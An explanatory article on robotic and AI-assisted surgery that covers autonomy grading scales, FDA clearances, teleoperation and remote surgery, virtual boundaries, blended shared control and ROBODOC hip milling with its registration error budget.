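# AI-assisted and robotic surgery: how authority is divided between surgeon and machine

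## Surgical robots and how their autonomy is graded

A surgical robot is a powered, computer-controlled machine that holds or moves an instrument in or on a patient's body. Engineers and surgeons have worked with these machines since the mid-1980s. Most of those in hospitals today copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. Some cut bone or remove tissue according to a plan that a surgeon approved beforehand. Researchers are also testing a few, such as SRT-H, that carry out a series of surgical steps on animal tissue outside a living body. The term "robotic surgery" covers all of these, so a patient can tell little from it about whether the surgeon or the machine will control the instrument.

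The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, long resisted calling surgical systems robots. In a background paper for a public workshop, the FDA (2015) wrote that the systems then in use were not surgical robots, because a robot by definition has some degree of autonomy. It preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which it describes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for the public, as devices the surgeon uses to control and move the instruments. The agency has since softened its position. On 2 and 3 December 2026 it held a workshop, announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026), on robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate from a distance.

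### The decisions in an operation

Surgery involves several kinds of decision, and some are much easier to hand to a machine than others. When a diseased gallbladder is removed, for example, the surgeon and patient first decide whether to operate. The surgeon then plans where to make the incisions and which instruments to use. During the operation, the surgeon has to recognise the anatomy, above all to tell the small duct that drains the gallbladder from the main bile duct close by. The surgeon also has to choose each next step, such as clearing away more fat or clipping the duct, and move the instrument to carry it out. Throughout, someone has to respond to problems such as a bleeding artery or a duct in an unusual place.

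Engineers usually divide the work into broader stages. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) divides it into gathering information, generating a plan and executing that plan. These stages begin after the decision to operate. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, instead divides autonomy into four functions, as described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022): generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. These functions apply to any of the decisions above. For example, software might generate three implant positions for the surgeon to choose from, or a robot might execute a cut while the surgeon monitors it.

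### The main families and their early history

The best-known surgical robots are controlled from a console. The surgeon sits away from the operating table, watches a camera view from inside the body and moves a pair of hand controls, and the instruments on the robot's arms follow those movements. This is called teleoperation, and it works from across the room or from much farther away. Da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical, is the standard example.

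Bone-cutting robots shape bone to fit an artificial joint. ROBODOC mills the bone along a programmed path. With Stryker's Mako, the surgeon moves the cutter, and the robotic arm resists when the cutter reaches the edge of the planned region, a software limit called a virtual boundary.

Image-guided robots line up a tool or a beam with a target on a scan. NeuroMate positions instruments for brain surgery, and CyberKnife aims radiation at a tumour while repeated X-rays track the patient's movement. Other robots remove tissue. AquaBeam cuts away prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete, and ARTAS harvests hair follicles for transplant.

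Bone was an early candidate for automation because it keeps its shape. A plan drawn on a scan is useful only after registration, the matching of the scan to the patient's body on the table. Soft organs are harder to match than bone because they shift and deform between the scan and the operation. Yip and Das overstate the case when they write that surgeons can register a plan to bone "without fail", since an error in the match displaces every cut that depends on it.

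Early surgical robots did not become steadily more autonomous. Yip and Das class Probot, an early urology robot, as supervised, meaning that it carried out the movements while a surgeon oversaw it. AESOP (Automated Endoscopic System for Optimal Positioning) was simpler, a voice-controlled arm that held the camera. In 1993 it became the first surgical robot that the FDA cleared, according to Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. It received 510(k) clearance, the US route to market for a device that its maker shows to be substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

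Da Vinci followed in 2000 and came to dominate fields such as urology, although the surgeon controlled every movement. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), regard this control as the key to its approval, because the instruments reproduced the surgeon's movements exactly and the machine made no decisions. Yip and Das noted in 2017 that da Vinci could already move by itself and lacked only the approval to do so.

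### The scale from 0 to 5

Carmakers had a standard for grading automation, J3016 from the Society of Automotive Engineers, but medicine had no equivalent. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels to start a discussion, and most later scales for surgery derive from theirs. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) reported that there was still no universal standard. Lee and colleagues then adapted the levels to surgery, with clearer rules for what the surgeon and the robot each do at every level.

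| Level | Yang and colleagues, with an example | Lee and colleagues, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands. Example: a teleoperated arm | No robotic equipment. Example: ordinary hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The human has continuous control and the robot gives some guidance. Example: a virtual boundary | The surgeon directly controls every movement, with support or guidance from the robot. Example: da Vinci |
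| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it. Example: a row of stitches along a line the surgeon indicated | The robot performs a preprogrammed action, using information the surgeon supplied. Example: AquaBeam |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The system generates strategies and the human selects or approves one. Example: a powered artificial leg that adjusts when its wearer wants to move | The system generates plans for the individual patient, the surgeon picks or revises one, and the robot executes it. Example: the bone mill TSolution One |
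| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. Example: a "robotic resident" working under a senior surgeon | The robot selects the best plan itself and, once the surgeon approves, carries it out with minor updates. No example on the US market |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed. Example: a "robotic surgeon", in 2017 still science fiction | The robot plans and operates without approval and copes with every complication. No example |

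The largest practical change comes between levels 1 and 2. Up to level 1, the surgeon steers the whole time. From level 2 on, the surgeon gives a command, watches, and steps in if necessary, which Yang and colleagues call discrete rather than continuous control. At level 3, the software also works out a plan. At level 4, as Lee and colleagues define it, the robot may request help when its uncertainty passes a safe limit, but it must be able to finish the procedure even if the surgeon never intervenes.

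Researchers disagree on how to grade existing surgical robots. Da Vinci is level 0 under the 2017 definitions but level 1 under the 2024 definitions of Lee and colleagues, who reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot. Attanasio and colleagues follow the older usage and describe commercial surgical robots as "solidly resting at Level-0", yet their example of level 1 is Mako, which is also a commercial product.

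The disagreement about the higher levels matters more. Lee and colleagues put robotic bone milling at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at level 4, together with laser eye surgery. Level 3 fits better, because a level 4 robot has to select the plan as well as carry it out, and in bone milling the surgeon selects the plan. The case for level 4 is based only on who executes the cut. Once the surgeon has validated the plan and registered the anatomy, the robot removes the bone in a programmed sequence, with no human hand guiding the tool.

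Attanasio and colleagues distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous" behaviour. An automatic system behaves predictably and makes only small adjustments, so it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system can make a new plan. Bone milling, though impressive, is automatic, so the lower grade fits it better. Grading a system by the name of its task causes similar problems. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) lists tissue resection (surgical removal) as a level 4 feature, but AquaBeam removes prostate tissue at level 2 on the scale of Lee and colleagues.

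### What the FDA had cleared by 2023, and since

Lee and colleagues used their scale to grade surgical robots cleared for the US market from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and identified 49 distinct robots. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, the highest level any robot reached. The level 3 robots were TSolution One for bone surgery, iSR'obot Mona Lisa for prostate biopsy and ARTAS for hair transplants.

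Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data. Such data were more common for the more autonomous robots, available for all three at level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Makers had reported machine learning to the FDA for only two robots and advertised it for three more whose FDA summaries did not mention it.

Lee and colleagues interpret their results as a trend toward greater autonomy, but the evidence for that is thin. Two of the three robots at level 3, the highest level in the review, first gained clearance in 2011 and the third in 2015, so only one was new during the review period. The increase was at level 2, where three of the four robots first gained clearance in 2017 or later. Even these dates are approximate, because the review grouped older generations of a robot with the newest one, and a robot may have first been cleared before it had the feature that earned its grade.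 One researcher did the screening, partly from manufacturers' websites. Nearly all the robots were graded level 1, so the overall pattern would hold even if a good number were regraded.

The FDA has since cleared two more surgical systems, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, as Alexander (2025) reported in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*. By its December 2026 workshop, the agency had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The difference between that figure and the 49 systems counted by Lee and colleagues is not a reliable measure of growth. They excluded radiation machines such as CyberKnife because these need no incision, and the FDA may count differently. The FDA is also revising what it expects makers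 to submit, in draft guidance that Kelly (2026) covered in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*.

### Why one number is not enough

Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most autonomous function. They place Senhance, a system for keyhole surgery, at level 2, and its features include automated camera control. A reader who saw only the grade might wrongly think that Senhance operates by itself.

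A single grade leaves out a lot, as a knee replacement shows. TSolution One, a robot used for this operation, has a grade of 3. Applying Lee and colleagues' definitions to each decision separately gives roughly the following grades.

| Decision | Who or what settles it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Surgeon and patient | 0 |
| Planning | Software drafts a plan for the patient's own anatomy; the surgeon revises or approves it | 3 |
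| Recognising anatomy | Software matches the scan to the bone from reference points; the surgeon identifies the ligaments, vessels and everything else | 2 for the bone, 0 for the rest |
| Choosing the next step | The approved plan sets the course of the milling; the surgeon decides when to start it and what happens before and after | 2 during milling, 0 otherwise |
| Moving the instrument | The robot mills the bone; the surgeon opens the knee, fits the implant and closes the wound | 2 during milling, 0 otherwise |
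| Responding to trouble | The surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool, and intervenes | 0 or 1 |

Some of these grades are arguable, especially the one for registration. But the grade of 3 is based on the planning, and for much of the operation the surgeon works as surgeons did before robots. If the hospital used Mako instead, the grade for moving the instrument during milling would drop to 1, because the surgeon would be moving the cutter. Yip and Das saw little technological reason for this difference and attributed it to the FDA approval process and to how much of the procedure people thought was safe to hand to a computer.

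A robot's level also doesn't measure how dangerous its work is. In the 2024 review, every robot for neurosurgery or chest surgery was at level 1, while a machine that harvests hair follicles was at level 3. A slip in the brain or beside a major vessel can kill, whereas a badly harvested follicle means a lost hair. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific". Yang and colleagues made a similar point when they proposed the scale, noting that a level 3 robot that helps someone at home and a level 3 robot that operates can pose quite different technical and regulatory problems. They thought this set medicine apart from driving, because medical robots work on an almost unlimited range of tasks, in settings with very different risks.

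## How surgeon and software share each movement

On a da Vinci, a computer measures the surgeon's hand movement, alters it and sends the result to motors that move the instrument. There is no mechanical link between hand and instrument. The surgeon chooses where the instrument should go, while software sets how far and how smoothly it travels and can stop it. In other systems, the software does more. Mako's arm pushes back against the surgeon's hand, and some experimental systems add their own movements to the surgeon's.

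### From hand to instrument tip

When the surgeon moves one hand 30 mm to the left to bring a grasper up to the gallbladder, sensors measure the angle of every joint in the hand control many times a second. The computer combines these angles with the known lengths of the control's links to work out where the hand is and which way it points. Because the computer passes on only the change since the last reading, the surgeon can press a pedal, called a clutch, to disconnect the instruments, move both hands back to a comfortable position and carry on from there.

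The software then filters out tremor. Even a steady hand shakes roughly 8 to 12 times a second, faster than most deliberate surgical movements, so a filter can weaken the fast part of the signal and pass the slow part. A simple filter with its cutoff at 5 cycles a second lets through about 45% of a tremor of 10 cycles a second, but makes the instrument trail the hand by about 32 milliseconds. Lowering the cutoff to 2.5 cycles a second lets through only about 24% but doubles the lag. The filter also weakens quick deliberate movements, because it separates movements only by speed.

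The software then scales the movement down. At a ratio of 3:1, the 30 mm hand movement becomes 10 mm at the instrument tip, and any tremor left after filtering shrinks by the same factor.

The computer now has a target for the instrument's tip and must find joint angles that will put it there. Keyhole surgery makes this harder because the instrument's shaft passes through a small port in the abdominal wall and has to pivot at that point to avoid straining the tissue. To move the tip left, the robot has to swing the outer end right. Da Vinci's arms hold the pivot point in place mechanically, but a general-purpose robot has to calculate movements that keep it there. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes such a calculation for a humanoid robot holding ordinary handheld instruments.

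The software searches for the wrist position that brings the instrument's tip closest to its target location and angle. It adds a penalty of w × max(0, |θ| − 45°), where θ is the bend in the instrument's handle, 45° is the handle's mechanical limit and w is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows with each degree beyond it. Near the limit, the software therefore gives up some accuracy at the tip to avoid overbending the handle, so the instrument stops short of where the surgeon's hand directed it.

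### When the software stops the instruments

The instruments follow the surgeon's hands only under certain conditions, such as when the surgeon is looking at the video. Da Vinci's console has a head sensor, and by default the system blocks teleoperation if the user looks away, according to the documentation for the dVRK, a research kit built on da Vinci hardware. If the surgeon pulls out of the display during an operation, the arms lock in place, as Intuitive's *Problem Solver* describes. On the older da Vinci Si, the surgeon also had to wait for staff to finish any camera calibration, according to a draft user manual from Intuitive Surgical (2014).

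The same manual divides faults into recoverable and non-recoverable. Staff can clear a recoverable fault from a touchscreen and continue. Pressing the red emergency stop button triggers a recoverable fault, ends robotic control and leaves the instruments in their last commanded position. After a non-recoverable fault, staff have to remove every instrument from the patient, restart the system and reinsert the instruments. The console has no video during the restart. If staff cannot safely remove an instrument, Intuitive Surgical tells them to watch its arm closely to make sure it does not move.

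Stopping the robot does not always make the patient safe. Closed grips stay closed after an emergency stop, though they may hold less firmly, so an instrument that was pulling on the bowel may keep pulling. Staff at the table then have to open the grips by hand and, if necessary, move the arms away for open surgery. If someone unplugs the cart that carries the arms, its battery lasts long enough for staff to remove the equipment but is not meant for finishing the operation.

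### Force feedback on da Vinci 5

Surgeons using earlier da Vinci models had to judge force mostly by eye, from how the tissue stretched. Da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in March 2024, can also let surgeons feel that force. A sensor in the instrument measures the force at the tip, and motors in the hand controls push against the surgeon's fingers to match. The software thus affects the surgeon's next movement without choosing it, because a surgeon who feels resistance will usually ease off.

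Intuitive reported up to 43% less force on tissue in preclinical trials, as Brusco (2024) noted in a news report on the clearance. The clinical study, however, gives reason for caution. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2024), Intuitive followed 53 patients for 30 days and compared them informally with the same surgeons' earlier robotic cases. Two of the 21 gynaecology patients were readmitted, and one needed another operation. Readmissions for vaginal bleeding were more common than with the previous model.

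As a result, the labelling now rules out the force feedback needle driver, the instrument that holds the needle for stitching, in hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and myomectomy (removal of fibroids), and recommends the ordinary needle driver instead. The summary gives no cause for the bleeding. Surgeons who could feel the tension may have pulled their stitches less tight, but two readmissions are far too few to tell.

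Later software also shows the force on an on-screen gauge, according to Innolitics. The FDA cleared a further submission for force feedback instruments on 11 March 2026 (FDA, 2026).

### Automatic camera control

In ordinary keyhole surgery, an assistant holds the camera, and the view drifts or shakes as the assistant tires. Earlier automatic systems mostly kept the instrument tip in the middle of the picture, so the camera copied every jerk of the tool and lost its target when tissue covered the tip.

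In *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a system the habits of good camera operators. They split surgical videos into events, such as an instrument starting to pull on tissue or smoke clouding the view, and grouped the camera movements that followed into a small set of strategies. They then trained a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to use the live picture to pick a strategy and choose a direction for the camera.

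For each of six kinds of camera movement (three shifts and three rotations), the model can output only −1, 0 or +1, meaning backward, no movement or forward. A conventional controller sets how far the camera moves, keeps the pivot at the port and enforces the safety limits. The surgeon can give spoken instructions or override the system. A wrong output from the model can therefore send the camera the wrong way, but it cannot by itself cause a large jump.

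On silicone models and pig tissue outside the body, the system kept the view 35% better centred than junior surgeons did, with 62% less shaking. It is unclear from these results how well the system would work during bleeding, or whether experienced camera operators would do better. Automatic camera movement also creates a problem for teleoperation, because the surgeon at the console steers relative to the picture. If the camera turns by itself in the middle of a movement, "left" on the screen becomes a different direction in the patient. The software therefore has to update the mapping from hand to instrument immediately or hold the camera still until the surgeon's hand stops.

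### Delay and remote surgery

A surgeon can teleoperate from outside the operating room, but distance adds delay. Suppose 0.2 seconds pass between a hand movement and the moment the surgeon sees its result. An instrument tip moving at 20 mm/s travels 4 mm in that time. Even if the surgeon stops the instant the picture shows the tip touching a vessel, the tip ends up 4 mm further on, and the surgeon's reaction time adds to that distance. At 5 mm/s the delay adds only 1 mm, so surgeons can compensate by moving more slowly, though the operation then takes longer. Delay also disturbs force feedback, because a push that arrives late can drive the surgeon's hand the wrong way.

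Liang and colleagues cite 150 ms as the ideal upper limit on delay for surgical robots. Cameras, video compression, screens and motors all add to the network delay. The review *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists a total delay of about 171 ms for operations over 3,000 km and 176 ms for another series over roughly 190 km. At these ranges, the equipment seems to matter more than the distance. However, a third series is listed at only 31.5 ms, so the studies may not have measured quite the same thing.

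The best evidence on patients comes from *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a trial in China that randomly assigned 72 patients with prostate or kidney tumours to a surgeon in another city or one in the same hospital. The cities were 1,000 to 2,800 km apart, and the mean round-trip network delay was between 20 and 48 ms. A second console stood in the patient's operating room so that a local surgeon could take over.

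Surgery was successful for all 32 patients who had remote operations and for 30 of the 31 who had local ones. Success meant that the operation went as planned, without major injury or a switch to another method. The one failure happened before anaesthesia, when equipment crushed a cable and delayed the operation by three days.

Wang and colleagues concluded that remote surgery was no less reliable than local surgery, within a margin of 10 percentage points. That margin is generous, and the trial was small. If the true failure rate were 9%, a run of 32 successes would still occur about one time in 20. The surgeons had each done more than 500 robotic operations, dedicated lines carried the signals, and the operating teams judged success themselves. The trial supports remote surgery under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about ordinary hospital connections or rare failures.

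Remote surgery is nonetheless spreading. *Kirurg opererade patient 2 400 kilometer bort* (Karlgren, June 2026) reported that a surgeon in London operated on a patient in Gibraltar, 2,400 km away. *Kirurg opererte pasient 240 mil unna* (Digi.no, 2026) reported that the Chinese robot used has the CE mark, which allows its sale across the EU.

On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel operated from a hospital in Florida to remove the prostate of a man 35 miles away, the first such operation between two US hospitals. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reported that a qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient and that the operation was part of an FDA-authorised study. The study had already included nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda in Angola, more than 7,000 miles apart. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km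 a second, so a signal takes at least 110 ms to make that round trip, whatever robot is used.

Remote surgery still requires surgical staff beside the patient to place the ports, change instruments and take over if the link fails. It may therefore bring a specialist to a hospital that has general surgeons more easily than it can bring surgery to a place without them.

### Humanoid robots controlled by surgeons

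In July 2026, Liang and colleagues reported the first operations on live animals with humanoid robots, two gallbladder removals in pigs at the University of California San Diego. One senior surgeon at a console controlled the robot, a Unitree G1, which used handheld instruments fixed in adapted mounts. The Next Web's article on the operations explains that human surgeons drove every movement, although its headline, *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, and some others suggested that the robots had operated by themselves.

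Accounts differ on how much a second robot did. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports that two humanoids performed one of the operations side by side. According to the researchers' paper, a second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first operation, and a human assistant did most of that work in both operations. The paper is the better source because it describes the procedure step by step. In both operations, the team withdrew one robotic arm and clipped the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot.

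| Measure | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon was actively moving instruments | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times the team repositioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses longer than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Complications | No major ones | Minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver bed |

With only two animals, the study cannot show whether the improvement came from learning or chance, and the times leave out the pauses. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, told the university that the humanoid was just as precise as a specialised surgical robot, but the study's measurements do not support that. The tip strayed about 1.3 mm from a straight line, close to the 1 mm typical of clinical robots, but it missed an 80 mm circle by about 10 mm. In a standard peg-moving exercise, 13 surgeons averaged 118 seconds with da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 when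 they used the same type of handheld instrument themselves.

The humanoid also trailed the surgeon's hand by about 156 ms, even without a long-distance link. A hand moving at 20 mm/s travels about 3 mm in that time. The robot's joints sometimes overheated, and staff covered its arms with gloves, which would not meet sterility standards for human surgery.

The case for humanoids rests mostly on cost and space, not on better decisions by the machine, since they can use a normal operating room and ordinary instruments. In a separate study at Johns Hopkins, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a humanoid body could do an assistant's physical work while a human operator did all the thinking.

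### Virtual boundaries

In the examples so far, the surgeon supplies the movement and the software passes it on, scales it or stops it. A virtual boundary adds a rule about where the instrument may go. Louis Rosenberg, who developed the idea for the US Air Force in the early 1990s, compared it to a ruler, which helps a person draw a straighter line but leaves them to move the pencil. Some boundaries guide a tool along a path, as a ruler does, and others keep it out of a region, such as the bone outside a planned cut.

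The software stores the boundary as a surface, usually a flat plane or a mesh of small triangles. Many times a second, it finds the nearest point on that surface and checks which side of it the tool is on. On the allowed side, it does nothing. On the forbidden side, the simplest rule treats the boundary as a spring:

F = k × p

In the formula F = kp, p is how far the tool has gone past the boundary, k is the stiffness and F is the force pushing the tool back by the shortest route. With k = 2 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes with 10 newtons (about the weight of a litre of water) gets 5 mm past the boundary. With k = 20, the same push gets only 0.5 mm past. Most systems also add a force that opposes speed, so that the tool settles against the boundary without bouncing.

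Software can set a soft limit on movement, which the surgeon can feel but still push through, or a hard limit, which the surgeon cannot deliberately cross. A hard limit is fairly easy to build on a teleoperated robot, because the software can withhold any part of a command that would carry the instrument past the limit. It is harder to build when the surgeon's hand is on the arm, because the motors have to overpower the surgeon. The arm can only be made so stiff, since its motors make corrections at intervals and start to vibrate if each correction is too strong.

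Mako uses this second arrangement. For a knee replacement, the software builds a model of the bone from a CT scan, and the surgeon approves a plan for the implant. Markers pinned to the bones let a camera track the leg, so the boundary moves with the leg. The surgeon then guides a saw mounted on the robotic arm. The arm holds the blade in the plane of the planned cut, lets the surgeon move it freely inside the outline and resists at the edge. If the blade crosses the edge, the system can cut power to the saw. The surgeon chooses when to cut, how fast and in what order, and can stop by releasing the trigger.

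If registration is off by 2 mm, or a marker shifts during the operation, the arm resists just as firmly at the wrong edge, and the surgeon cannot feel the difference. This is dangerous because a surgeon who has learned to trust that resistance may push the saw up to it less carefully than they would without a robot. The boundary also protects only what is in the plan, so a ligament inside the permitted outline gets no protection. The surgeon still has to watch the blade and hold soft tissue out of its way.

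### Blending the surgeon's command with the robot's

A boundary does nothing until the tool reaches it. In a blended system, the robot has its own idea of where to go and contributes to every movement. The usual formula is a weighted average:

u = a·u_surgeon + (1 − a)·u_robot

Software can combine the surgeon's and the robot's commanded velocities as a weighted average, where a is the surgeon's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the surgeon commands 10 mm/s straight to the right, while the robot, aiming at a target further forward, commands 6 mm/s to the right and 8 mm/s forward. With a = 0.7, the instrument moves right at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 mm/s and forward at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 mm/s.

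| Surgeon's share, a | Speed to the right | Speed forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (teleoperation) | 10 mm/s | 0 mm/s |
| 0.7 | 8.8 mm/s | 2.4 mm/s |
| 0.3 | 7.2 mm/s | 5.6 mm/s |
| 0 (robot alone) | 6 mm/s | 8 mm/s |

Whoever sets *a*, the weight used to blend the surgeon's commands with the software's, decides who is in charge. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave this approach its standard form in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013), a study of robot arms in general. They split the problem into predicting what the person wants and deciding how much to help. To predict the goal, they assumed that people move fairly efficiently toward what they want, so a goal is unlikely to be the right one if the path so far would be a long detour on the way to it.

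For example, suppose the surgeon could be heading for either of two vessels, and the movement so far implies a detour of 1 mm if the target is vessel A and 5 mm if it is vessel B. If likelihood falls with e^(−detour/2), the scores are 0.61 and 0.08, which makes A about 88% probable. A designer might give the robot no share of control below 60% confidence and let its share rise steadily to half at 100%. At 88%, the robot's share is then about 0.35, leaving the surgeon's share, a, at 0.65. Dragan and Srinivasa's user study suggested that the right amount of help depends on the person as well as on the robot's confidence.

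Recent systems replace the list of goals with a general-purpose neural network. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for household tasks, such as picking up and placing objects, and was not tested in surgery. The user states the task aloud, and the network moves the arm toward the object. Shortly before the gripper closes or opens, the system hands control to the user, who steers with a joystick. This happens only when a detector on the wrist camera finds that contact is near and the network is about to move the gripper. The user can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

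While the user is steering, Assistron treats the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of what the user wants. It generates a movement that fits both that measurement and the network's training, instead of averaging two finished commands. A setting for how imprecise the measurement is plays the role of a. In the simplest case, where the uncertainty in both the user's and the robot's commands is bell-shaped, this gives the same result as averaging. For example, if the uncertainty is 1 mm for the user's command and 2 mm for the robot's, the user's share is 2² / (1² + 2²) = 0.8.

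The difference matters when there are two good options. Suppose a vessel lies straight ahead. The surgeon steers around it on the left, moving 6 mm/s left and 8 mm/s forward, while the robot steers right at the same speeds. With a = 0.5, averaging these two safe commands cancels the sideways movements and sends the instrument straight into the vessel at 8 mm/s. A method like Assistron's can in principle settle on one side, though Song and colleagues did not test it near anything as fragile as a blood vessel.

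Wrong guesses about intent are harder to fix. In the example of the two vessels, the probabilities must add up to 100%, so the software may report 88% confidence in vessel A even if the surgeon is heading for a bleeding point that is not on the list. The software then pulls the instrument away from the bleeding. This is most likely in an emergency, when the surgeon departs from the usual sequence and has the least time to work out why the instrument feels wrong.

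The surgeon's natural response is to push harder, which creates a further hazard. Suppose the surgeon wants to move forward at 5 mm/s while the robot pulls back at 10 mm/s, with a = 0.5. The surgeon then has to command 20 mm/s, since 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the software detects its error and returns full control in one step, a jumps to 1 and the instrument lurches forward at 20 mm/s, four times the intended speed. In the 0.2-second delay from the earlier example, it would travel 4 mm.

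Designers can reduce the danger by capping the instrument's speed and lowering the robot's share as soon as the two commands start to oppose each other. They can also show the surgeon when the robot is contributing and in which direction. Handing back control gradually prevents the lurch, but the robot then keeps pulling the wrong way for a little longer.

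## Machines that carry out a plan the surgeon has approved

When a robot carries out an approved plan, most of the surgeon's judgement goes into the plan and into checking that it lines up with the patient. Once the robot starts cutting, the surgeon mainly watches and decides whether to stop it.

### Hip replacement with ROBODOC

In a hip replacement, the surgeon fixes a metal stem into a cavity inside the thighbone. Surgeons normally shape this cavity with hand tools, but the ROBODOC robot mills it to match the stem.

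The original procedure started with a small extra operation, in which a surgeon put metal pins that would show up on a CT scan into the thighbone. The surgeon then used planning software called Orthodoc to choose a stem and move its outline around a three-dimensional image of the bone until the size, depth and angle looked right. Approving that position also fixed the shape of the cavity and the path of the cutter.

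On the day of the hip replacement, the surgeon opened the hip, removed the ball of the joint and fixed the leg in a rigid holder. The holder kept the leg turned outward and pulled as far as possible across the body, according to *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*. The surgeon registered the plan by touching a probe to each pin, then started the milling. A sensor halted the cutter if the bone slipped, and the surgeon could halt it at any time. After the milling, the surgeon inserted the stem by hand and closed the wound.

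Later versions do not use the pins. Instead, the surgeon touches many points on the exposed bone, and software matches these points to the bone's surface on the scan.

### Registration and the error budget

Registration starts with two sets of positions for the same points, p₁, p₂ and so on in the scan and q₁, q₂ and so on in the operating room. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that make this total as small as possible:

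E = Σ |R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

The software then applies the same rotation R and translation t to the whole plan. A small fitting error E means the measured points fit well, but the cut can still land in the wrong place. If the rotation is wrong by 1°, a part of the bone 100 mm from the pins is off by 1.7 mm. Points measured on the bone's surface can also fit well when the rotation is wrong. The shaft of the thighbone is roughly a cylinder, so points taken only from the shaft fit almost equally well if the software rolls the bone a few degrees around its long axis. Surgeons therefore have to spread the points out and include some irregular features.

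The scan may also be wrong. With the early hip robots, staff fixed a bar along the patient's leg to reveal any movement during the CT scan. The bar could not reveal every movement, because the leg could pivot around it without moving it. *Irregular rotation and shift of computer-assisted femoral stem implantation in THA* (2003) notes that surgeons had reported misplaced implants despite the makers' claims of high accuracy.

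An error budget combines the separate sources of error. Suppose the typical error is 1.0 mm for registration, 0.5 mm for tracking the bone and 0.8 mm for cutting. If the three are independent, their squares add up:

total = √(1.0² + 0.5² + 0.8²) = √1.89 ≈ 1.4 mm

The total is less than the simple sum of 2.3 mm because independent errors are rarely all in the same direction. If these figures are standard deviations along one axis and the errors follow a bell curve, about one operation in 20 will miss by more than 2.7 mm.

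| Change to the system | Total error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.37 mm |
| Halve the cutting error, to 0.4 mm | 1.19 mm |
| Remove the cutting error completely | 1.12 mm |
| Halve the registration error, to 0.5 mm | 1.07 mm |

In this example, halving the registration error helps more than buying a perfect cutter.

The budget treats registration error as random, which is reasonable across many patients. But a single operation usually relies on one registration, so any error in it shifts the whole cavity in the same direction. If the registration is off by 3 mm, a robot that can repeat its movements to within 0.1 mm will mill an accurately shaped cavity 3 mm from where the surgeon wanted it. Milling again with the same registration would reproduce the error. A hospital can therefore infer little about where the implant will end up from the manufacturer's repeatability figure.

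### What the surgeon can notice during the cut

A surgeon can see a large error, such as a cutter heading for the wall of the bone, and can see soft tissue getting caught or hear the cutter labouring. A 2 mm error deep inside the thighbone is much harder to spot because bone and irrigation fluid hide the cutter's tip.

The monitor may not reveal a registration error, because the software draws the cutter on the scan using the same registration that guides the robot. If the registration is wrong, the drawing is wrong by the same amount, and the cutter appears to be on the planned path. The surgeon needs an independent check, such as touching a landmark that was not used in the registration and seeing whether the monitor shows the probe in the right place.

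A second scan after the operation is more reliable, but it comes too late to change the cut. In *Increasing the quality of preoperative planning and intraoperative application of computer-assisted systems* (1998), researchers used this check on 14 human thighbones in a laboratory, measuring the angles on CT before and after implantation.

Stopping a robot partway through milling a bone is safer than stopping partway through much soft-tissue surgery, because the surgeon can usually leave the bone half-milled while switching to hand tools. However, stopping does not restore bone the robot has already removed.

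### The German trial of ROBODOC

*Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial that randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or manual surgery, with the same type of implant in both groups, and followed them for two years. The system failed in 13 (18%) of the 74 operations that began with the robot, and surgeons had to finish those by hand.

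| Outcome | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean operating time | 107 min | 82 min |
| Mean difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
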